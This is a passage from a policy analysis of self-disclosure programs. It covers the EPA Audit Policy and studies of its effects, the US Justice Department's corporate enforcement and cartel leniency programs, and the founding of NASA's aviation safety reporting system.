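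The second condition excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring it was legally required to do. EPA's examples are compulsory emissions monitoring on a smokestack, compulsory sampling of waste water, and an audit required by a settlement. The condition concerns only how the company found the violation, so a company can still qualify if the law required it to report the violation afterwards. The exclusion makes sense if the discount is meant to encourage searches that would not otherwise happen. But whenever lawmakers make another kind of audit compulsory, they remove its findings from the program. EPA faced a version of this problem with settlements that require a company to set up a comprehensive environmental management system. It decided that violations found through such a system can still qualify, because companies might otherwise refuse to agree to one.

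The fourth condition is meant to deter strategic disclosure. A company that reports a violation after learning of an inspection normally gets no penalty reduction, much as Kaplow and Shavell would advise. EPA may make an exception if the company didn't know it was under civil investigation and reported in good faith.

The bar on repeat violations stops a facility from reporting the same failing every year and getting the discount each time, because an earlier violation counts even if EPA reduced the penalty for it under the policy. The 3 years run from the date someone notified the company of the earlier violation, regardless of when that violation took place.

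Under the eighth condition, a company that finds a serious danger gets no promise of leniency for reporting it, even though an early report would be most valuable in that case. EPA has softened this in practice. A release of pollution does not automatically disqualify a company, and by April 2000 EPA had never denied credit under either the serious harm clause or the danger clause. A company that fails the condition may also get a smaller penalty reduction under other policies that reward good faith.

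EPA will also generally not recommend criminal charges against companies that meet conditions two to nine. The Justice Department makes the final decision, and the policy does not protect individual employees. EPA withholds this benefit if senior managers were involved in the violation or willfully blind to it. This exception is the only part of the policy that deals directly with a company that preferred not to know about a violation, and it applies only to possible crimes.

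### What a company exposes by auditing

EPA promises not to request an audit report or use one to start an investigation. But if it has independent evidence of a violation, it can ask for whatever it needs to establish how serious the violation was and who was at fault. It may also ask for the report to check whether a company qualifies for the discount, but says it does so only when the information isn't available elsewhere. In a criminal case, the company has to hand over the part of the report that revealed the violation.

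This protection is weaker than a use limit, which would bar EPA from using a self-report as evidence against the company that made it. It protects a company from an inspector who wants to search its files without a specific suspicion, but not from one who already has a lead. It also doesn't bind private plaintiffs. EPA makes settlements under the policy public, and in its *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) it said it also expected to release most disclosures, including unresolved ones, fairly soon after receiving them. EPA was "optimistic" that this would not deter companies from disclosing, because a company whose violations are wholly in the past faces little risk of a citizen suit.

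The portal treats minor and serious violations differently. About half of the disclosures EPA was receiving concerned failures to report under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals on their sites. If such a disclosure meets all the conditions, the portal immediately issues a notice that closes the matter without a penalty, so the company has certainty within weeks. EPA spot-checks a sample of these disclosures. Nearly everything else, including all illegal emissions, gets a letter of acknowledgment in which EPA promises to decide whether the company qualifies if the agency ever considers enforcement. A company that discloses illegal emissions may therefore wait indefinitely for a decision.

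This arrangement also makes it hard to know how often EPA refuses relief, because in many cases the agency neither grants nor refuses it. The portal can send a letter of ineligibility to a company that misses a deadline or fails a condition. EPA reports the number of disclosures, about 500 to 620 a year from 2016 to 2020, but not the number of refusals.

### How many violators come forward

In a 1999 EPA survey, 88% of the companies that had used the policy said they would use it again. The survey did not include companies that had decided against using it, which appear to be the large majority. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) found that 1,158 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that EPA regulated disclosed a violation in 2001. Among roughly 631,000 hazardous waste facilities, 5 in 10,000 disclosed a violation of any environmental law that year.

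Inspectors visited 3% of the hazardous waste facilities in 2001 and found violations at about a third of those. They go to the more suspicious sites, so the rate elsewhere was probably much lower. But even at a tenth of the rate inspectors found, some 20,000 facilities would have been in violation, and only 325 disclosed anything. Some of the others will have broken the law deliberately or found the problem and quietly fixed it, and many presumably never checked.

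### How serious the disclosed violations were

Pfaff and Sanchirico examined 137 cases from the policy's early years, 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations. They compared these violations with those EPA pursued in the ordinary way over the same period, in some 17,000 administrative cases and 1,000 court cases. The penalties here are those EPA proposed before any discount.

| | Audit Policy | Administrative cases | Court cases |
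|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of reporting or record-keeping rules | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Average proposed penalty per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The percentages exaggerate the difference a little, because three very large cases, including GTE's, accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 Audit Policy violations. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, more than 70% still concerned reporting. Penalty data were missing for about half of the ordinary cases, which are also not a random sample, since EPA pursues what it considers serious. The pattern has lasted, with reporting violations under the right-to-know law making up more than half of all disclosures between 1995 and 2020.

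Pfaff and Sanchirico offer several explanations. Companies may disclose many paperwork violations to distract EPA from something worse, a strategy the two had warned about in their theoretical work. The discount also favors paperwork violations, because a company that fails to file a form saves little money, so nearly all of its penalty is gravity and EPA waives nearly all of it. In five of the seven cases other than GTE's for which they had the breakdown, the economic benefit was 2% of the penalty or less. Missing forms may also cost less to find than leaks. Finally, a company can rarely be sued over a reporting failure it has corrected and disclosed, whereas illegal emissions can support a private claim.

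The policy's second condition probably contributes as well. It excludes violations found through monitoring and sampling that the law requires, and companies often discover illegal emissions that way.

If companies were auditing thoroughly but reporting only minor findings, the policy would be encouraging them to look for violations but failing to make them report the serious ones. If they were auditing only their paperwork, it would be failing at both. The case files can't show which explanation is right, because they have no record of a company that finds a leak, repairs it and tells nobody. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that such a company might well count as a success for the policy.

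### Whether inspections bring in reports

In theory, a company should be more willing to look for violations and report them when outside detection is more likely. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested the prediction about reporting with a large data set on the Audit Policy. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Stafford found a similar pattern among hazardous waste facilities. A typical facility had a 0.02% chance of disclosing in 2001, and the chance was about twice as high if inspectors had visited it in the previous five years. A state immunity law also about doubled the chance.

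*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found that inspections and enforcement did not make disclosure more likely. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that did not use the policy but were caught breaking the law in the same period. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones, and again they mostly disclosed reporting violations.

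The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. Every company in the second group had been caught, so most must have had some contact with regulators. Comparing companies that confessed because of an inspection with companies that an inspection may have exposed will hardly show the effect of inspections. Stafford compares disclosers with all hazardous waste facilities, including the 89% that inspectors had not visited in five years. That is the better test of whether the threat of inspection matters.

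None of this is strong evidence about how companies decide whether to look for violations. A company that has just been inspected may carry out its first serious audit, or it may report a violation it already knew about and had hoped to keep quiet, and both appear in the data as disclosures.

### How regulators treat disclosers afterwards

A company that reports a violation may face fewer inspections as well as getting the discount. Stafford examined whether facilities that disclosed violations in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002, controlling for size, type, location, and record of inspections and violations. The typical hazardous waste facility had a 1.87% chance of being inspected, which fell to 0.04% if it had disclosed a violation. Averaged across all facilities, disclosure cut the chance by about four fifths. Facilities with a violation in the previous five years had the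 largest absolute drop, from 15.33% to 0.08%, slightly below the chance for a facility with a clean record that had also disclosed.

EPA never promised fewer inspections in return for disclosure. It said in 1986 that an agreement to forgo inspections would be "fraught with legal and policy obstacles", but added that facilities could expect good environmental performance to count when inspectors set their priorities. Stafford worries that a company could exploit such an "enforcement holiday" by reporting some missing labels and then committing a more serious violation while inspectors stayed away. With so few disclosers the damage would be small, but it would grow if EPA advertised the benefit to attract more of them.

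The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 325 of the facilities had disclosed anything, and they differed from the rest in ways that the data may not capture. To account for these differences, Stafford uses state immunity laws, assuming that they affect whether a facility discloses but do not otherwise affect whether it is inspected. States that grant immunity may also be more lenient with companies in other ways, which would weaken the assumption, although the laws had no significant direct relationship with inspections in her data.

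An inspection holiday would do no harm if the companies that received it had earned it. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with clean past records that committed to police themselves under the Audit Policy later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Facilities with poor records that made the same commitment did not measurably improve, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny of them.

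This contradicts Stafford, who found that inspections fell most at facilities with poor records. The two studies cover different laws, and air inspectors may have been more discriminating than hazardous waste inspectors. If Stafford is right, the policy gives its greatest reward to the companies that regulators have most reason to watch, whereas Toffel and Short's findings suggest that regulators can mostly tell which disclosers to trust. In the final version of their article, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement they received was warranted.

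A better compliance record is weak evidence by itself, since a facility with fewer inspections will have fewer violations on file. The fall in toxic releases is more persuasive. It is also the closest this literature comes to showing that companies searched harder for faults, because a facility that does so should have fewer accidents. But disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company with a new, more conscientious manager might report old violations and run its plant better, and it would have run the plant better even without the discount.

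Toffel and Short treat disclosure mainly as a signal that helps regulators identify companies that are serious about compliance. The signal works only if it is too hard for other companies to imitate. Toffel and Short criticize regulators for making voluntary programs so easy to join that membership reveals nothing, and consider the Audit Policy better than most because a company has to admit to a violation. That argument is less convincing when a company admits to an unfiled form and pays no penalty. Regulators can infer less from a company's disclosure when the penalty reduction is larger.

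### Whether companies audited more

The most direct evidence on companies' decision to audit is a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which EPA cites in support of the policy. More than half of the responding companies said they would expand their environmental auditing in return for reduced penalties. However, companies had an obvious interest in telling EPA that lower penalties would make them behave better, and the survey measured their intentions before the policy took effect. More than 90% of the companies that already audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. This answer is harder to dismiss, and suggests that inspections were already prompting audits without reduced penalties.

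State laws provide further, though weak, evidence. Stafford found that immunity laws and state self-policing policies were associated with more disclosures, while privilege laws made no significant difference. A privilege protects what a company learns from an audit but gives it no reason to report the findings. Privilege laws might therefore have led to many more audits that a study of disclosures would not detect.

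Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that EPA test their idea of lowering the fine when a company's own audit helped inspectors establish a violation, even if the company had not disclosed it. This would reward a company for looking for violations, even ones it would never choose to report.

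## The US Justice Department's programs for companies and cartels

The US Department of Justice runs two leniency programs for companies that report their own crimes. Under its general policy, a company that reports misconduct, cooperates, fixes the problem and gives up the profits from it can expect to escape prosecution. A separate program covers cartels, which are groups of rival companies that secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. It spares only the first member to confess. Economists have studied the cartel program far more closely. It works through each offender's fear that an accomplice will confess first, which the EPA Audit Policy lacks.

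### From a bribery pilot to a single policy

Prosecutors rewarded self-reports case by case before they published any terms. In 2010, the department agreed not to prosecute the drilling company Noble for foreign bribery because Noble had disclosed the bribery early, cooperated fully and taken extensive remedial measures, according to White & Case (2026). Other companies had no promise of the same treatment.

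In April 2016 the Justice Department unit that prosecutes foreign bribery started a pilot program with published terms. The department made the program permanent in 2017 and extended it to the whole Criminal Division in 2018 (Department of Justice, *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*). Some companies that report themselves still face a criminal case because the offense was especially bad. In 2023 the department raised their discount on the fine from 50% to between 50% and 75% (Covington, *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023)).

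Before May 2025, the Department of Justice's policy counted the involvement of senior executives as an aggravating circumstance. A company with aggravating circumstances could avoid prosecution only if it reported immediately and already had an effective compliance program that had uncovered the misconduct. In May 2025 the Criminal Division dropped both requirements and left the decision to prosecutors' judgment. The change made it easier for these companies to avoid prosecution, but it also removed the part of the policy that most directly rewarded companies for looking for misconduct.

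On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice extended a slightly revised version of the policy to all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust ones. It replaced the policies of individual offices, including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had issued two weeks earlier. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the older policies typically offered companies less or carried more risk, so a company's treatment could depend on which office took its case.

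### What counts as a voluntary and timely report

A report counts as voluntary only if the department did not already know about the misconduct, no leak or government investigation was imminent, and the company had no existing obligation to tell the department. This last condition excludes less than EPA's, which rules out anything a company finds through legally required monitoring. A company that has to notify another regulator can still qualify, but generally only if it also reports to prosecutors. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes an exception for good-faith reports made only to a regulator, "if appropriate under the circumstances".

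EPA gives companies 21 days to disclose. The Justice Department sets no number and asks for disclosure within a reasonably prompt time after the company becomes aware of the misconduct. Under the May 2025 text of its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the company has to prove that it was prompt, and the department encourages it to report before it finishes its own investigation. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* found that none of the department's letters to successful companies identifies the date from which promptness was measured, which could be the first allegation or the moment the company confirmed it.

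The chemical company Albemarle lost the chance of paying no fine because it took too long to report bribery to the Justice Department. It learned around August 2016 that its agents and employees had bribed officials at state-owned oil refineries in Vietnam, Indonesia and India, but did not tell the department until January 2018. JD Supra's *Better Late Than Never* describes how the department decided that 16 months was too long. Albemarle had made about $98.5 million from the scheme. It still received a non-prosecution agreement and 45% off the fine for its cooperation and remediation.

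A company can also lose its place to one of its own employees. The department began paying whistleblowers in 2024, and an employee who reports a crime to both the company and the department could easily reach the prosecutors first. The department therefore treats the company's report as voluntary even if the employee reported first, as long as the company reports as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the employee's internal report. The May 2025 version of the policy let companies take the full 120 days, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Without a rule like this, companies would have more reason to discourage internal complaints. But the rule covers companies that learn of a problem from an employee, and gives no special reward to those that find one by searching.

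### Cooperation, remediation and aggravating circumstances

Cooperation means giving prosecutors every relevant fact that legal privilege doesn't cover, whether or not they ask. A company never has to waive attorney-client privilege. It must name everyone involved, whatever their rank, and attribute facts to particular sources instead of giving a general account. It also has to preserve documents, including those held abroad, make employees available for interviews and point prosecutors to evidence that other people hold. Under the 2026 policy, it should make its outside agents available too. Covington expects this to cause practical difficulties because the department has interpreted "agent" broadly. A company starts with no cooperation credit and earns it step by step.

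Remediation includes finding the root cause of the misconduct and building an effective compliance program. The company must also discipline the people responsible and those who failed to supervise them, and stop employees from improperly deleting records. The department will consider whether the company tests its compliance program, which means it expects a company to keep looking for problems after reporting one.

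A company can lose the promise of no prosecution if there are aggravating circumstances. These include the seriousness of the offense, how widespread it was within the company, the harm it did, and the company's record of earlier offenses. On earlier offenses, the May 2025 version counted a criminal case within the last five years over similar misconduct. The 2026 version adds the words "or otherwise based on similar misconduct". Paul Weiss reads this as covering earlier criminal cases of any age. Covington reads it more broadly, to cover any similar misconduct at any time. If Covington is right, a company that audits its past and finds an old incident may be collecting evidence against itself, even if the incident never led to a case.

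The policy doesn't protect individuals, and the company has to help prosecutors identify those involved. This can discourage a company from reporting even when a report might benefit its shareholders, because the managers who decide may themselves be prosecuted and imprisoned.

### Three possible outcomes

A company that meets all the conditions gets a declination, a public letter in which the department declines to prosecute. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct (disgorgement) and compensate victims. EPA also normally takes back the economic benefit.

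A "near miss" is a good-faith report that doesn't count as voluntary, for example because the department already knew. Companies that reported properly but had serious aggravating circumstances are treated the same way. If such a company has cooperated and remediated fully, the department will normally offer a non-prosecution agreement, a contract under which it won't bring charges if the company keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and doesn't require the company to pay for an independent monitor. The fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range that federal sentencing guidelines recommend. The May 2025 version fixed this discount at 75%, so near misses may now get a smaller one.

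In all other cases prosecutors choose the form of the case, its length and the fine. They may still take up to 50% off the fine for a company that never reported anything but cooperated once they caught it. If the bottom of the guideline range is $100 million and the company made $20 million from the offense, the outcomes compare like this:

| Outcome | Typical route | Fine | Profits repaid | Total |
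|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prosecution | Voluntary report, full cooperation and remediation, no aggravating circumstances | $0 | $20M | $20M |
| Near miss | Good-faith report that came too late, or aggravating circumstances | $25M–$50M | $20M | $45M–$70M |
| Everything else | No report, or incomplete cooperation or remediation | $50M or more | $20M | $70M or more |

The discount for companies that cooperate after being caught makes cases easier to prosecute, but it also weakens the incentive to report. On these figures, a company that would cooperate fully if caught pays $20 million if it reports in time and risks $70 million if it keeps quiet. Reporting saves it money on average only if its chance of being caught is above 29%. Without the discount, keeping quiet would risk $120 million, and reporting would save money at any chance above 17%. The incentive is weaker still for a company that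 reports but gets only 50% off. It pays $70 million, the same as if it had waited for the department to catch it and then cooperated.

Besides fines, companies fear criminal convictions, which can lose them government contracts or their license to operate, and independent monitors, which are expensive and intrusive. Avoiding these makes a declination or a non-prosecution agreement more valuable than the table shows. The risk of lawsuits by customers or shareholders makes a declination less valuable, because the department publishes its declinations.

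The last row of the table can include both a company that hid an offense it knew about and one that never looked. The main reward for looking comes instead from the sentencing guidelines, which lower the fine for a company that had an effective compliance program when the offense took place. A company loses that reduction if it discovers the offense and unreasonably delays reporting it.

### The first cases under the 2026 policy

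The Department of Justice announced the first declination nine days after the policy took effect, in *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation with Balt SAS*. Balt, a French medical device company, had allegedly bribed a doctor at a state-owned French hospital from about 2017 into 2023 to buy its products. It reported the alleged bribery while still investigating internally, and agreed to give up about $1.2 million. A grand jury indicted a consultant and a former executive of Balt's US subsidiary. Each faces up to 20 years in prison on the money laundering charges.

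Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is a better example of a company that may not have known it was committing an offense. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold more than $70 million worth of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US licenses. The products were foreign-made, but an unusual US rule covered them because they were produced with American technology. According to the declination letter from the Department of Justice (2026), Bosch's compliance staff were poorly equipped to interpret the rule, and the company missed several chances to spot the problem when other companies raised it. Bosch maintained that these were mistakes and that it had not broken the law willfully, which would be necessary for a crime.

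The department declined to prosecute, and Bosch agreed to give up its profits of $11,430,098 from the sales. Bosch also owed a civil fine of $36,184,680 to the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules (Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). The two departments counted $7,829,069 of the fine toward the profits Bosch had to give up, so it paid about $39.8 million in total, roughly three and a half times what it had earned. The letter declining prosecution does not protect any individual, and the department can reopen the case if it learns something that changes its assessment.

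Bosch's four years of overlooked warnings didn't count as an aggravating circumstance. This makes sense if the aim is to get companies to report, since many that discover an old mistake will also discover that somebody had warned them. But it does little to encourage a company to take the first warning seriously. For Bosch, the civil fine and the cost of remediation, including 66 new compliance employees, were the stronger incentive to do so.

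The first near-miss agreement came on October 27, 2026. Extreme Networks, a US company, had sold networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer whose owner was under sanctions. Extreme Networks reported the sales when it expected press coverage of them, so the report didn't count as voluntary. The department gave it credit for an earlier good-faith investigation of the matter and for its cooperation and remediation (Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026)). The company agreed to pay a fine of $487,860.92 and forfeit the same amount. With a discount of 50% to 75%, the undiscounted fine would have been about $1 million to $2 million.

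Extreme Networks reported when outside detection was already almost certain, so Kaplow and Shavell's rule would give it very little reward. The department cut its fine by at least half. That may be sensible if the aim is to get the company's help with the rest of the investigation, but it does little to persuade other companies to report before a journalist contacts them.

### How many companies report

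The department publishes its declinations, but they don't show how many companies came forward and received a less favorable outcome, or how many found a crime and didn't report it. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counted six resolutions in 2025 that cited voluntary disclosure: one plain declination, three declinations in which the company gave up profits, and two non-prosecution agreements. Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted five corporate declinations that year, more than in recent years. More followed in 2026, including one in July, when the department's new fraud division declined to prosecute the eye-care company Campus Eye over an alleged scheme in which Medicare and other insurers paid over $3.7 million for duplicate and unnecessary tests (Sullivan & Cromwell).

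These numbers are far below EPA's 500 or so disclosures a year, and too small to show much about the policy's effect. Gibson Dunn found that the number of declinations with repayment of profits stayed fairly constant for four years, even though the department made its terms more generous in 2023 and again in 2025. That could mean better terms don't bring in many more companies. But cases take years to finish, and Gibson Dunn thinks the 2025 outcomes almost certainly came from reports made under the previous administration, so the effect of the 2025 changes won't be visible for some time.

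### Leniency for the first cartel member

The department's Antitrust Division introduced leniency for cartels in 1978 and received about one application a year for the next fifteen years. In 1993 it rewrote the program to give automatic leniency to companies that reported before an investigation began. Applications rose to more than one a month. The division didn't change the policy again until April 2022, according to Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates*.

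The first company or individual to report a cartel and meet the conditions avoids criminal charges altogether. Everyone else in the cartel can face prosecution. Companies risk fines of $100 million or more, and individuals risk up to ten years in prison. The division grants two types of corporate leniency:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| What the division knows | It has received no information about the cartel from any source | It may be investigating, but lacks evidence likely to lead to a lasting conviction of the applicant |
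| Division's discretion | None, if the company meets the conditions | Must also be satisfied that leniency would not be unfair to others |
| Current employees | Protected from prosecution if they admit their part and cooperate | Protection at the division's discretion |

The table draws on the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, as quoted by Arnold & Porter (2022), and on Competition Policy International (2022). The cartel program treats employees very differently from the general policy. A manager who took part in a cartel has good reason to support the company's reporting it, because a Type A application protects the manager too, whereas an executive in a bribery case has reason to oppose a report.

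Applicants for either type of leniency must confess as a company, cooperate until the end of the prosecutions, and try to compensate the victims. The Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* (2022) also requires them to remedy the harm and improve their compliance programs. A company that forced others into the cartel, or clearly led it, can't get Type A leniency.

The 2022 update added a requirement that a company report promptly after discovering the violation (Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*). Before that, a company's lawyers could discover a cartel, prepare a confession and keep it ready in case a rival seemed about to talk. The division counts discovery from the day the company's board or lawyers first learn of the conduct, and allows time for a preliminary investigation to confirm it. The company must prove that it reported promptly. The rule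 applies to both types of leniency (Crowell's *More Boxes to Check for Leniency Applicants*).

A promptness requirement pushes a company that has just found a cartel to report it. But a company whose lawyers have known for a year can no longer expect leniency, so it has lost its main reason to confess, and the cartel may continue. Promptness is measured from when the board or the lawyers learn of the cartel, so the knowledge of a sales manager who takes part in it doesn't count. A company therefore doesn't lose its eligibility by failing to search for cartels, but its head office also gains nothing from searching unless it fears that someone else will report first.

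The division also has a rule that rewards searching. A company that is too late to get leniency for one cartel can report a second cartel in another product, which earns it leniency for the second and a larger discount on its fine for the first. If the company doesn't report the second cartel and the division finds it, prosecutors ask for a harsher sentence. Lawyers call the reward "leniency plus" and the harsher treatment "penalty plus". Together they give a company under investigation good reason to check its other businesses. The penalty applies whether the company failed to look or found the cartel and didn't report it.

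### Private damages

Leniency protects a company only from criminal prosecution by the department. Overcharged customers can still sue, and US antitrust law entitles them to three times their losses. They can also collect the whole amount from any member of the cartel. If three companies each overcharged their own customers by $100 million, a court could order any one of them to pay $900 million, and it couldn't make the other two contribute.

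Congress responded in 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act. If a company with leniency also helps the customers who are suing it, it pays only the actual damages, which Clifford Chance (2022) call "detrebling". It is responsible only for its own sales, so in the example it would owe $100 million. The customers can pursue the other members for the rest, which makes it more expensive to confess second and so more attractive to confess first.

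A company that confesses is still certain to pay the $100 million, which it might never have to pay if nobody reported the cartel. Confessing also exposes the company to claims and prosecutions in other countries, where it has to apply for leniency separately.

### Why a race works among conspirators

Two companies, A and B, have fixed prices. Each would pay $100 million in fines and damages if convicted, and $10 million in damages if it confessed first. If both keep quiet, the authorities have a 20% chance of catching them, and each makes another $30 million from the cartel. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of getting there first. A's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

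| | B keeps quiet | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | −10 (a gain) | 100 |
| A confesses | 10 | 55 |

A does better by keeping quiet if it is sure that B will too, and by confessing if it expects B to confess, so its choice depends on how much it trusts B. With these numbers, A confesses if it thinks there is more than a 31% chance that B will.

Larger cartels are more fragile. In a cartel of five, suppose each member thinks that each of the others has a 10% chance of confessing. The chance that at least one of the other four will confess is then 34%, which is already high enough to make confessing the better choice. Members also know that the others are doing the same calculation, so a rumor or a dismissed employee with a grudge can start a rush to confess.

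The authorities' own ability to detect the cartel matters less than in the earlier model of a company acting alone. Even if they had no chance of finding the cartel, A would confess if it thought B was more than 47% likely to confess. Doubling the penalty for conviction to $200 million would lower that threshold to 30%. If a company acting alone had no chance of being detected, no fine would have any effect.

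It is important to give the whole reward to one company. If the second to confess got a 50% discount, A could wait for B to confess and then follow, and A would confess first only if it thought B was more than 50% likely to confess. In practice, prosecutors offer later applicants smaller discounts for pleading guilty because they need witnesses, and this weakens the race to confess somewhat.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo tested the mechanism in laboratory experiments in which participants chose prices and could form cartels. *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015) found that larger fines strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them, apparently because participants feared betrayal. Offering leniency to those who betrayed their partners strengthened the effect. But the earlier *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012) found that the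 cartels that still formed under leniency were more stable, and that prices fell consistently only when the experimenters paid participants to report. Students playing for small sums may also trust each other less than executives who have worked together for years.

A company that breaks the law alone can race only its own employees to report, and the Justice Department's general policy deliberately eases that pressure by giving the company up to 120 days to catch up. A cartel member also already knows that it has committed an offense, or at least the people who attended the meetings know. The race leads such a company to report. It leads a company to investigate only when its head office suspects that a subsidiary has joined a cartel and that another member might report first.

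### Whether leniency uncovered more cartels

Researchers can count only the cartels that authorities discover, so a fall in discoveries could mean either that there are fewer cartels or that they are better hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore examined how discoveries changed over time. If the 1993 reform made cartels easier to detect, discoveries should have jumped at once, because many existing cartels were suddenly at risk. If it also deterred new cartels, discoveries should later have fallen below their original level, because there were fewer cartels to find.

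Miller modeled 20 years of the division's cartel prosecutions and estimated that leniency increased the rate at which cartels were detected by 62% and reduced the rate at which new ones formed by 59%. As a simplified example, suppose 100 cartels exist, the division finds 10 a year and 10 new ones form each year. With a detection rate 62% higher, the division finds 16 in the first year. If only about 4 new cartels now form each year, the number in existence shrinks until the division finds only about 4 a year.

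The main difficulty is that this is one reform in one country, and other things were changing at the time. During the 1990s the division shifted its attention to large international cartels, which take more work per case, and that alone could have reduced the number of later prosecutions. The deterrence estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how cartels form and break up, while the jump in discoveries is easier to see in the raw data.

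Later work supports the finding that leniency helps authorities detect cartels, but is less clear about whether leniency deters them. Brenner (2009) found that the leniency program the European Commission introduced in 1996 gave the Commission more information and shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no evidence that it destabilized cartels in the short term. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019) compared countries that adopted leniency laws at different times. After adoption, authorities convicted more cartels and companies' profit margins fell, which suggests that some cartels stopped. Companies also merged with their competitors more often, perhaps because a merger is a legal way to get some of the benefits of a cartel.

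Harrington and Chang (2015) showed in theory that leniency can increase the number of cartels. An authority whose prosecutors spend most of their time on leniency applications may investigate fewer cartels on its own. Members of stable cartels, who don't expect a partner to confess, then have less to fear, so the authority can also end up with fewer confessions.

### The fall in applications

Leniency applications have fallen in many countries. The OECD, which collects figures from competition authorities around the world, found that they fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020. Applications to the European Commission roughly halved between 2014 and 2016, according to Ysewyn and Kahmann (2018). The Antitrust Division treats applications as confidential and doesn't routinely publish the number it receives, so the trend in the United States is harder to measure.

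Lawyers mostly blame the burdens of confessing. Private damages claims have become more common, particularly in Europe, and a company with customers in many countries may have to apply to a dozen authorities and cooperate with each of them for years. The 2022 changes to the US policy added conditions. Richard Powers, then the division's head of criminal enforcement, described the changes as an effort to "minimize the unknowns" for applicants, but a company can't be sure in advance that the division will decide it reported promptly.

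A second explanation is that the authorities have become less threatening, so cartel members fear discovery less and have less reason to report themselves. Harrington and Chang describe this effect. Better concealment would have a similar result, since members who use disappearing messages or put few agreements in writing leave less evidence for each other to hand over.

The fall could also be a sign of success, since applications eventually decline in Miller's model because leniency has deterred new cartels. An authority could test this by continuing to search for cartels without waiting for confessions. If it found fewer than before with the same effort, deterrence would be the likelier explanation. Finding as many as before would suggest that cartels still form but their members have stopped confessing. In July 2025 the Antitrust Division began offering whistleblowers a share of the criminal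 fines that result from their reports, which raises the risk of detection in either case.

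## Aviation safety reporting: confidential reports and waived sanctions

In the United States, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. Companies that disclose pollution or bribery, by contrast, report to an authority that can punish them. NASA removes the names from the reports before sharing them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. A regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anybody, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report in time. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA also has separate programs for airline employees and for airlines themselves.

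### Why NASA collects the reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

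The FAA started a reporting program in April 1975 and offered to waive punishment for people who reported, but few used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this largely to distrust. Pilots and controllers had helped the FAA study near collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s, and they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports as an "honest broker". NASA began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. The main organizations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend it to their members after the FAA agreed to leave airline names and aircraft models out of the database. This reassured reporters but made it harder to trace a hazard to a particular airline or aircraft.

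Under the original waiver, if anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA would not punish anyone involved. A copilot could therefore describe the captain's mistake without getting the captain into trouble. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and it dropped the case if one did. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still pursue recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct using its own evidence.

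### The dispute over immunity in 1979

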